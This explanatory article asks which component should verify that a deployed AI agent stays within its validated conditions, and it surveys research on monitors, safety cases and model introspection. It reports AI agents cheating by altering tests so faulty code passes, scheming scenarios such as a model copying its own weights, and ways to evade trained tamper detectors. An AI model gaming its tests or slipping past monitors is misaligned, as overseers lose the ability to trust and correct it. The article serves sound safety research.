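# Which component should check whether an AI system is still within the conditions it was validated for

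## What is compared with what, and which components could do it?

Alignment, in AI research, is the degree to which a system pursues the aims that its developers and users intend. Developers assess it mostly by running the system on many tasks, including some designed to elicit misconduct, and counting how often it misbehaves. Each test takes place under particular conditions: the system's weights (the numbers that training produced), the precision of its arithmetic, its instructions, tools and memory, and the kind of task. The *validated envelope* is the recorded set of conditions under which developers tested the system's alignment and found it acceptable. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly advises releasing agents only within "validated operational envelopes".

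Conditions change after release as developers update the weights, operators rewrite the instructions, and the system's memory fills up. Some component then has to compare how the system runs now with the record of how it ran during testing. Three parts of the system could do this: the model, the software around it, or a separate monitor that neither can alter.

### A coding agent and its parts

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in natural language and carries out a sequence of actions that a language model chooses as it goes. A hypothetical payments company uses an agent to repair bugs in its billing software. An employee describes a bug, and the agent finds the fault, edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change for review.

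The *model* is the trained network: its weights and the computation they perform on an input. It takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot open a file on its own. The *scaffold*, which many authors call a harness, is the ordinary software that turns the model into an agent. At each step, the scaffold assembles a prompt from the standing instructions (the system prompt), the agent's notes from earlier sessions, the bug report and the results so far. It sends the prompt to the model, finds the command in the reply, runs it and adds the output to the next prompt. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) describes this layer as also setting how many steps the model may take and whether anything checks an action before it happens.

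The *serving stack* underneath is the hardware and low-level software that load the weights and do the arithmetic. The payments company may never see it, because a model provider often runs it. An *isolated monitor* would be an additional checking program that the model and the scaffold cannot alter or bypass. In the example, it is a small program on a separate machine that receives a copy of the traffic between the scaffold and the serving stack, and it can revoke the agent's access to the code. No command that the scaffold runs can reach the monitor's files.

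Suppose the company tested the agent in March and recorded the envelope below. All the values are invented. A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, and "cheating" means altering a correct test so that faulty code passes it.

| Condition | Recorded value or limit | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | digest 7c1e…b09a | exact identity |
| Precision | bf16, a 16-bit number format | exact identity |
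| System prompt | digest a44f…2d17 | exact identity |
| Tools | read file, edit file, run tests, submit change | exact identity |
| Memory size | at most 50 notes and 10,000 tokens | range |
| Task types | bug repair in the billing code | range |
| Cheating rate | at most 20 in 500 test tasks (10 in 500 in March) | behaviour |

### Why evidence of alignment has conditions

This dependence is clearest in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched such arguments about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. In one of them, evaluators stage situations that would tempt a scheming system, such as an apparent chance to copy its own weights to an outside server. If the system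 never schemes in these situations, the evaluators conclude that it probably will not scheme after release. That conclusion assumes that the system's alignment properties hold throughout deployment, which Balesni and colleagues describe as the assumption common to all alignment arguments. The assumption can become false after release if someone modifies the system in a way that undoes those properties, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on new data), or if someone steals the weights or tampers with them.

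Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, include a similar premise among four explicit claims. Their case concerns a research agent trained through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and the training rewards the winner. They argue that training reaches a near-equilibrium of this game, that at such an equilibrium the agent errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases, that the error rate does not drift past a slightly larger bound ε during deployment, and that the setting can tolerate an error rate of ε. The claim about drift depends on developers continuing to retrain the model during deployment, with every answer open to debate. They say it fails where a few errors could do great harm.

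The two cases need different checks. Balesni and colleagues' argument requires the system to be the same one the evaluators tested, so the check should confirm that the weights match. In Buhl and colleagues' argument, the weights change by design, so a comparison with March's weights would fail at the first retraining, and the check should track the error rate instead. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in robots that keep learning. Because a fingerprint of the weights is out of date after the first update, it proposes fingerprinting a fixed document that sets out the robot's purpose, authority and permitted skills.

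Safety assurance specialists have complained that this upkeep gets too little attention. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on alignment safety cases for leaving out what happens over a system's life. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the argument that, without controlled changes and renewed testing, evidence about one version of a model doesn't guarantee anything about the next. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that changes outside the model, such as a scaffold update or a new tool, can also invalidate old evidence.

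Tests of whether a scaffold changes a model's safety have given mixed results. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside each of five scaffolds for scientific work. It counted an attack as successful if at least one of three tries produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of the plain requests when tested alone and to 72% inside a scaffold named DrugAgent, with the same weights. Yet DrugAgent made no difference to GPT-6-Luna on those requests, and another scaffold, STELLA, left all four models at or just below their starting rates.

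*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that the type of scaffold had a small effect on average, explaining 0.5% of the variation in measured safety across six models and about 60,000 scored answers. The scores of individual models changed much more. With a scaffold that splits a question into pieces and merges the answers, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Part of that scaffold's effect is an artefact, because it drops the answer options from most of the multiple-choice sub-questions and so changes what the test measures. But the payments company runs one model in one scaffold, so an average over six models gives it little reassurance about that pairing.

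### The check written out

Write the system's present condition as a list of measurements, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ), with one for each row of the table, and the envelope as a list of permitted sets, *E* = (*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ). The check is then:

**pass if and only if *s*ᵢ ∈ *E*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*.**

In the example, *n* is 7. *E*₁ has a single member, the March digest of the weights. *E*₅ contains every memory size up to 50 notes and 10,000 tokens, and *E*₇ contains the counts from 0 to 20. If any row is out of bounds, the whole check fails. A failure means that the test evidence no longer covers the system. The system has not necessarily become dangerous, and may even have become more cautious.

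The formula treats each row separately, so it can pass combinations nobody tested. If the company validates the old model with the old prompt and a new model with a new prompt, then enters both weights digests in *E*₁ and both prompt digests in *E*₃, the check will pass the old model with the new prompt. DrugAgent's very different effects on two GPT models show why this matters. Huyut ran four open models in five scaffolds on simulated banking cases. The share of correctly handled cases varied by 11.5 percentage points between scaffolds for one model and hardly at all for another. The statistical test for this interaction fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07), so the result is only suggestive. Huyut recommends validating the pair of model and scaffold, which here means a separate envelope for each tested combination.

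An *exact identity* entry permits only one value. It suits whatever should stay fixed between releases, but even a harmless edit, such as a corrected comma in the system prompt, fails the check. Operators often round each weight to 4 bits so that a model fits on a smaller machine. The record then has to identify the exact build, because builds with the same bit count can behave differently. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) 10.3 points less often than the original. In a different test, where Kaya forced the opening words of a compliant reply, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original. One common 4-bit format shifted neither model's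 behaviour, although another build with the same number of bits per weight did shift Qwen's.

A *range* entry permits any value within limits. Counting notes and tokens is easy, but deciding whether a request to "tidy up the refund logic" falls under bug repair is much harder, because the limits of a task type depend on meaning. A range can also be set on the wrong quantity. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents repair outdated tests over ten harmless sessions and keep their own notes, then gave them coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that they could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated 29% of the time without notes and 74% of the time with its notes. A note telling the agent to update failing tests takes up one line and would pass any limit on memory size. In related experiments on permission to act without confirmation, Liang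 and colleagues also rated how broadly each note was worded, and the ratings did not reliably predict unsafe actions, so reading the notes would not have reliably revealed the problem either.

That leaves *behaviour* entries, which record a measured rate and require that it has not changed. They are the closest to what people care about, but checking them is slow and the results are noisy. In March the agent cheated on 10 of 500 tasks, or 2%. If its true rate is still 2%, a fresh run of 500 tasks will exceed the limit of 20 less than once in 500 runs. If the true rate has risen to 5%, a run will detect the rise only about four times in five. Nobody can run 500 coding tasks before each request, so this check can run nightly or weekly at best.

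But only a behaviour entry can register a change in a condition that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding agent in the spring of 2026 to three changes in the software around the model: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept erasing the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt that capped the length of replies. The table above has a row for the system prompt but none for reasoning effort or the handling of past reasoning. These changes reduced quality, and nothing suggests that they reduced alignment, but similar changes could. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem, so a behaviour entry helps only if its test tasks happen to exercise what changed.

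### Hashes, declared settings and the running state

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same digest, and even the slightest change yields an unrelated one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The function's design makes it infeasible to construct a different file with a given digest. The company can therefore record 64 characters instead of keeping a copy of a weights file that takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and still detect a change to a single weight. It cannot tell from a mismatch whether the change was large or did any harm.

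A digest also describes only the bytes that were hashed. If the scaffold hashes the weights file on disk while the serving stack still holds an older copy in the chips' memory, the digests match even though the wrong weights are running. A *declared setting*, which is the entry in a configuration file, label or version name, can therefore differ from the *running state*, which is what the system is computing with now. In the formula, *s* has to be the running state, but it is very easy to use declared settings instead.

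Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the serving of its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour. A label reading "Sonnet 4" would have been correct throughout. Another fault began with a mismatch of precision, whose effects Anthropic had first noticed in December 2024. Its models compute next-token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler for one type of chip converted some of the operations to a 32-bit format by default to save time. Two parts of the calculation then gave different results for the most probable token, and sometimes that token was dropped from consideration. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a different bug, in which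 a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Neither problem was in the weights, so a digest of the weights file would have matched throughout, and a configuration entry reading "bf16" would not have revealed the 32-bit operations. Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

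### Four jobs and three candidates

The check consists of four jobs, each of which needs a person or component to do it: *measuring* the running state, *keeping* the reference values (the recorded good values and ranges), *comparing* the two, and *acting* on the result. The monitoring loop in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) has the same four parts. It starts from a list of safety properties and an operational envelope, observes each event, evaluates it against the properties, and on a violation pauses the agent, rolls it back or escalates to a person.

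One component may do all four jobs, or several may share them, and each job can fail while the others work. For example, the scaffold might keep the reference digest of the system prompt in a file that it can also write to. If an update replaces the prompt and changes the stored digest to match, the new prompt will pass every later check, however careful the comparison is. Or the comparison might be sound but its result goes to a log that nobody reads, so the agent keeps running after a mismatch.

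The model is a candidate because it receives every instruction, note and tool result and can interpret their meaning, which the task-types row requires. Using it for the check requires no extra machinery. The model also performs the computation in question, so it might detect changes that no file records if it is at all capable of introspection (reporting on its own internal state through access that someone reading only its input and output lacks).

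The scaffold is attractive because its checks are exact. It assembles the prompt, holds the tool list and stores the notes, so it can hash or count them before each call with a few lines of ordinary code, and the same inputs will always give the same result.

An isolated monitor's result does not depend on the components it examines being honest or working properly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) favour isolated monitors for this reason in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and its companion report on agents calls for drift detection that runs independently of the agent and does not rely on the agent's own reporting. Security engineers' long-standing ideal for such a component is the reference monitor, which is always invoked, impossible to bypass, tamper-proof and simple enough to verify.

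## Can a model read its own weights or notice that its activations were altered?

A *self-check* is a comparison in which the model does both the measuring and the judging. The model needs access to whatever the check measures, and it has no access to its weights, the first row of the payments company's table. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by, layer after layer, to turn its input into a probability for every possible next token. They are not part of that input, much as a calculator's circuits determine the sum on the display without appearing there.

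### Why the weights are out of reach

A model's weights would not fit in its prompt if someone pasted them in as text. For example, a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. A context, the text a model can take in at once, of a million tokens holds about 4 megabytes of English, at roughly four characters per token. The weights are about 250,000 times larger than that, and the real ratio would be higher because long strings of digits use more tokens per character than English does. Feeding the file in piece by piece would take at least 250,000 full contexts, and the model would have to carry an intermediate result from each one to the next. To reproduce the March digest, it would have to compute SHA-256 over about 16 billion blocks of data without an error, which an ordinary program can do in about an hour.

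Self-reading is logically possible. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain its own description. His recursion theorem shows that for any computable procedure *f*(*p*, *x*), which takes the text of a program *p* and another input *x*, there is a program *e* that gives *f*(*e*, *x*) when run on *x*, so *e* applies *f* to its own text. The simplest case is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Half of it is instructions, and the other half stores the text of those instructions as data. When the program runs, it prints the stored text twice, once as instructions and once as data, which together make up the whole program.

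A network that describes itself is possible in principle, but ordinary training does not produce one. It would also be a poor check for alterations, because its self-description is stored in advance rather than measured from its running state. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, has the same problem. If someone adds a harmless instruction to it without updating the stored text, it still prints the original version. The scaffold could hash the weights file and put the digest in the prompt, but then the scaffold would be doing the measuring.

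Activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes for each token on the way from input to output, are more accessible to the model than weights. In a transformer, the design used by most current language models, each layer reads a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and adds its own contribution. Attention, a part of each layer, lets later tokens draw on the numbers computed for earlier ones. If someone changes the residual stream at layer 20, layer 21 receives the changed numbers, so the change could affect what the model writes. Researchers have tested whether models can report such changes by altering activations on purpose and then asking the models about them.

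### Asking a model about an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the experiment that most later work copies or disputes. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations as it read a request to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the concept of bread. Adding this vector to the residual stream, which is called steering, makes the model more inclined to talk about bread. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, added the vector while the model was answering, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

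A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently answered that it detected an injection, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model steered to write about bread could pass by inferring the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. To check whether steering just makes a model say yes more often, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer is no. The rate of yes answers did not rise.

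These are good controls, but the 20% comes from the best layer and injection strength Lindsey found in a search. Weaker injections usually went unreported, and much stronger ones made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the share of yes answers rose from 20% to 42% under injection, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. A deployed agent would also have no explanation, because someone tampering with it would not announce it first. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

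In another test, Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, replaced its answer with an arbitrary word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced word had no such effect. This suggests that the model's answer depends on its earlier internal state and not just on the text of the conversation. This is a problem for a self-check, because someone who can write to the activations can also change the model's answer about whether an output was its own.

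### What holds the report back

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and traced what produces the model's answer. Most of the work used Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. With a fairly strong injection, the model reported an injection on about 39% of trials, with no false positives. When the prompt did not mention that an injection was possible, detections fell and false positives rose.

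The ability comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, could first tell the two cases apart after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In Gemma, a very large number of weak signals in the layers just after the injection respond to it and together suppress a smaller group of "gate" features that otherwise push the model towards answering no. Restoring the top-ranked gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

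Training a model to refuse may also teach it to deny having internal states, and this default "no" could hide its ability to detect injected concepts. To test this, the experimenters deleted the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals. At a weaker injection strength, the deletion raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to one layer raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts absent from the vector's training, with no false positives.

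A prompt alone can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then asked it about the steering. The model could detect the steering only through the stored intermediate results for the earlier tokens. When the question was asked plainly, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with steering and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. The researchers also converted the activations of intermediate layers into word predictions and found a strong "yes" around layer 60 of 64, which the last few layers weakened.

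The same document, however, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, so wording that works for one model can make the check much less accurate for another. The Qwen model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that someone had fine-tuned its weights. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model cannot tell what kind of change they made. The payments company would need to know whether to inspect the weights, the prompt or the memory, and it could not learn this from such a report.

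### Eight open models that did no better than chance

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most negative result, from tests of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Its framework, OWMI, gives a model a question from an ordinary benchmark, alters one part of the model's computation and asks it whether anything changed. The altered part may be the residual stream at one layer, a single attention head (one of the units that pass information between tokens) or an internal feature. Each such run has a matching *sham run*, which uses the same questions but alters nothing.

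The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Give every run a score *g* for how strongly the model reported a change. Then:

**AUROC = P(*g* altered > *g* sham) + ½ P(*g* altered = *g* sham).**

This is the probability that an altered run scores higher than a sham run, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A model that reports a change on every run also gets 0.5, even though it catches every real change, because all its runs have the same score.

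Ferrara made over 78,000 measurements and found an AUROC of about 0.5007, meaning that an altered run outscored a sham about half the time, as expected by chance. That figure comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on only two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. There is less evidence on the other six, but results were also at chance in a smaller set of 508 pairs across all eight. In that smaller set, every readable answer from Qwen was that nothing had changed, while Mistral reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of shams.

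A null result like this could mean that the alterations left no trace or that the test was not sensitive enough to detect a report. Ferrara checked both possibilities. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a fact from a model's internal activations, distinguished altered runs from shams with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, where chance is 50%. Probes that read later layers made no errors on the 48 held-out examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report this kind of change. On alterations that were not in its training data, it classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams correctly, with an AUROC near 1.0.

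The ordinary Qwen model always answered "no", but its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in shams, and this confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara concludes that the information is present but gets lost between the internal state and the verbal report. That fits the default "no" in Gemma and the damping in Qwen's last layers. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found the same pattern with an injected "pain" state. The state changed a model's behaviour, a classifier could read it where the answer forms, and the model could learn to name it without error. Without such training, the model hardly reported it more often than in matched control runs.

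OWMI does not show what the strongest current models can do, because its largest model has 15 billion parameters and most of its runs alter a single layer. Models of similar size do well under a different design. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters by zeroing random activations (dropout) or adding random noise at every layer, for all the words of one sentence. When asked which of two sentences had been disturbed, all eight models reached about 80% accuracy or better once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. The researchers then asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, using only strengths at which the models could still answer easy questions. No model said yes more than 12.6% of the time when the sentence was undisturbed.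 At the highest of these strengths, most said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise.

The size and spread of the disturbance probably explain much of the difference from OWMI. It also helps that Fornasiere and colleagues disturb only one sentence of the prompt, so the model has undisturbed activations to compare with the disturbed ones. A lasting change, such as lower numerical precision, affects every token and leaves no clean part for comparison.

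### Introspection or a reaction to anything unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that Lindsey's trials cannot show what the model is detecting. Every trial was either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added a condition in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

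Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false positives on ordinary prompts, but they also labelled many prompt-only trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, manipulation through the text, and told the models to distinguish it from tampering with their activations. Llama performed near chance and chose activation tampering too often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

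Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text's initial representations did as well as the models, so success on the original task doesn't require access to internal states. When they removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the baseline.

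Singh and colleagues argue that accurate reports alone cannot show that a model introspects, even if it passes the three-way test, and that researchers also need evidence from inside the network. They compare introspection proper to reflection in programming, where a program uses values in memory and can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. By contrast, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very accurate without representing anything about the model's own states.

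Other work supports the idea that models detect a disturbance without knowing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials, but its rate of naming the right concept did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. The controls were less clean than Lindsey's, because at one of the better settings the injected Qwen model also said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so some of the detection was real, but a good part of the yes answers came from the steering itself rather than from detection.

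In smaller models, a bias towards answering yes can explain all of the apparent detection. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama 3.1 8B about injected thoughts and about unrelated matters, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, steering shifted the answers to both kinds of question towards yes by almost exactly the same amount (a correlation of 0.999). They recommend asking the model which of ten numbered sentences contains the injection, because a general bias towards yes cannot help it choose.

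Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind to answer the objection in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. The model sees ten labelled tokens, the text stays the same in every run, and the model must name the altered token or answer "none". The researchers score only the first token of the reply, so the model cannot draw on its own earlier output. Averaged over six labelling schemes, three models named the right token 44% to 66% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Writing the concept word into the prompt without injecting anything did not produce this accuracy. The researchers also found that a small group of attention heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change at all, while one or two different heads in a later layer help select the position.

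On this basis, Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection and introspection are not mutually exclusive. They count a model's detection of a change in its own activations as introspection if the report depends on the change, does not pass through the model's own output, and does more than turn the injected concept directly into words. This definition seems reasonable, but meeting it does not make the reports dependable. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in an earlier round, and false alarms depended heavily on the labels. With digits in their usual order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on 70% of runs with unaltered activations, but on only 13% when the digits were shuffled.

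Finding the altered sentence may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to pick out the altered sentence from nine, using activations from just before the model answers. In OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 37% of the time before the model had any training, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when the researchers altered the first layer, but only 37.7% when they altered the seventh. The architecture therefore carries the location of a large disturbance forward more or less automatically, and a model that learns to report that location has not necessarily learned to inspect anything else. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)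 reasonably describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

### Training a model to report tampering

If the information is there but models rarely report it, developers could train them to. Hahami and colleagues trained a Llama with 1 billion parameters, the smallest model they tried, on examples built from its own altered computations. Its average accuracy at picking the altered sentence out of ten rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, and its scores on general benchmarks dropped only slightly. The 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 16.8% to 28.3%. Training the smaller model with random vectors instead of concept vectors raised its accuracy only to 14.9%, so it had not learned to recognise disturbances in general.

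In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect when a concept had been injected into their activations and to name it. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. It had no false positives on clean inputs.

Detection is much worse for vectors unlike those in the training data. Rivera and Africa tested Gemma 2 9B with ten other methods of computing a steering vector for a concept. When a method's vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the training method's, the model detected about 90% or more of them. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, produced vectors with quite different directions, and the model detected 1% of them. An attacker who knew how the developers had trained the model to detect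 steering could choose a vector that it misses.

Detection did not protect the models either. When Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, each trained model gave the intended wrong answer more often than its untrained version. For Gemma, the rate was 14.1% before training and 39.6% after. This is partly because strong steering makes an untrained model produce gibberish, while a trained one still gives fluent but wrong answers.

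The training also damaged the models in ways that matter more to the payments company. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, though applying only nine-tenths of the weight change raised it to 33.2% without losing detection. Without any steering, the trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% before training. Adding a detector this way changes the weights, so the March evidence no longer covers the system. A developer who wants a model trained to report tampering would have to train it before validating it.

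### Why noticing something odd is not the check

Even a future model that reported every disturbance of its activations, with no false alarms, would not be carrying out the check described earlier, because a report that something feels unusual contains no measured value *s*ᵢ and refers to no row of the table. If the company wrote the March digest of the weights into the system prompt, the model would have the reference value but no measurement to compare with it.

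Such a model also applies the wrong standard. It judges what is unusual against its training, which has no fixed relation to what the company tested in March. Singh and colleagues' prompt-only trials show that a strange but untampered input can cause a false alarm, and a bug report full of corrupted log files might do the same. The model would probably miss the harmful notes that agents wrote for themselves in Liang and colleagues' experiments, because a line about updating failing tests is ordinary text.

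Present models are also far from that ideal, and asking them repeatedly would help only to a limited extent, because some injections go undetected almost every time. If each question had an independent 20% chance of exposing an injection, ten questions would expose 89% of them. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, however, Gemma detected the concept "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none, so ten questions would find the monuments vector no more often than one. Repeated questions also increase the chance of a false alarm. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and at that rate ten independent questions would raise at least one false alarm in 26% of untouched systems.

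A model's report that something seems odd could still be an easy way to trigger a proper check, and Ferrara's probes suggest that a separate component reading the activations would extract much more information from them than the model's own reports provide. Neither use gives the model a reference value that outlasts a change to the model itself, because its standard for what is normal is stored in its weights and is replaced along with them.

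## Can a model sense lasting changes in how it runs, such as lower precision?

Injected concepts and added noise are temporary, and only a researcher or an attacker would introduce them. *Quantization*, storing a model's weights in fewer bits, is a routine change that affects every answer for as long as the model runs. The second row of the payments company's table records that the agent ran in bf16 in March. The model could supply a measured value for that row if it could tell which format it was running in today, but not if it could only report that something was unusual.

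### How quantization works

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, splits the weights into groups of, say, 64. In each group, it spaces 16 values evenly from the smallest weight to the largest and moves each weight to the nearest value. In a group that runs from −0.30 to 0.30, the values are 0.04 apart, so a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. The file also stores each group's starting value and spacing, at 16 bits each, which adds 32 ÷ 64 = 0.5 bits per weight. A model with a billion weights then shrinks from 2 gigabytes to about 0.56. More elaborate methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model and use the results to choose rounded values that change its output less.

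Laptops and phones usually run a 4-bit copy of a chat model, not the version its developer evaluated. According to Kaya, a third party often makes the copy with a single command. This reduction in precision, called quantization, is also convenient for testing whether a model can sense its own condition. The experimenter knows each copy's exact format, and the prompt doesn't reveal it because every copy receives the same text.

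### Fingerprints that the models do not report

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, asked four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B) about their own quantization. Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients do not recognise their own impairment. The researchers made 8-bit and 4-bit copies of each model with GPTQ, AWQ and round-to-nearest, then asked every copy whether it contained any internal modification, whether its weights were quantized, and how many bits those weights used (16, 8 or 4). Each question came in 240 versions, to cancel out the effects of wording and option order, and each copy answered every version three times. Reasoning was switched off, so the models had to answer at once.

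The 8-bit copies answered much as the 16-bit originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama's and Qwen3-32B's answers barely changed, and answers varied widely between quantization methods. Izawa and colleagues think the shifts come from degraded performance rather than recognition of the change. It made no consistent difference whether a copy was shown one of its own answers to an ordinary question before being asked about quantization.

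To find out whether quantization leaves a trace that a model could report, the researchers trained probes to tell 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies apart. They first looked for a trace in the text by feeding replies from all three copies into the 16-bit original and training a probe on the resulting activations. It was right just under 40% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. They then gave the three copies identical prompts and trained probes on the copies' own activations. At the input layer, which they had not quantized, the probe did no better than chance. Its accuracy was close to 100% right after the first quantized layer and stayed above 80% in the last third of the network, where the signal weakens.

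A single reply reveals almost nothing about the precision at which a model is running. Fine-tuning models to judge replies helped little unless they could compare several. Given one reply from each of the 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit copies, the trained models identified the 4-bit reply more than 85% of the time, though they still confused the 8-bit and 16-bit replies. When they saw only one reply, their accuracy rose from about 33% to 38%.

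Training on the internal trace worked much better. Izawa and colleagues attached one *adapter*, a small set of additional trainable weights, to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of a model. All three copies received the same prompts, so the adapter could learn to give different answers only from differences in the activations. After training, every copy named its bit-width correctly for all 80 wordings of the question, including 20 that were not used in training. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies under three different labels, and accuracy stayed at chance.

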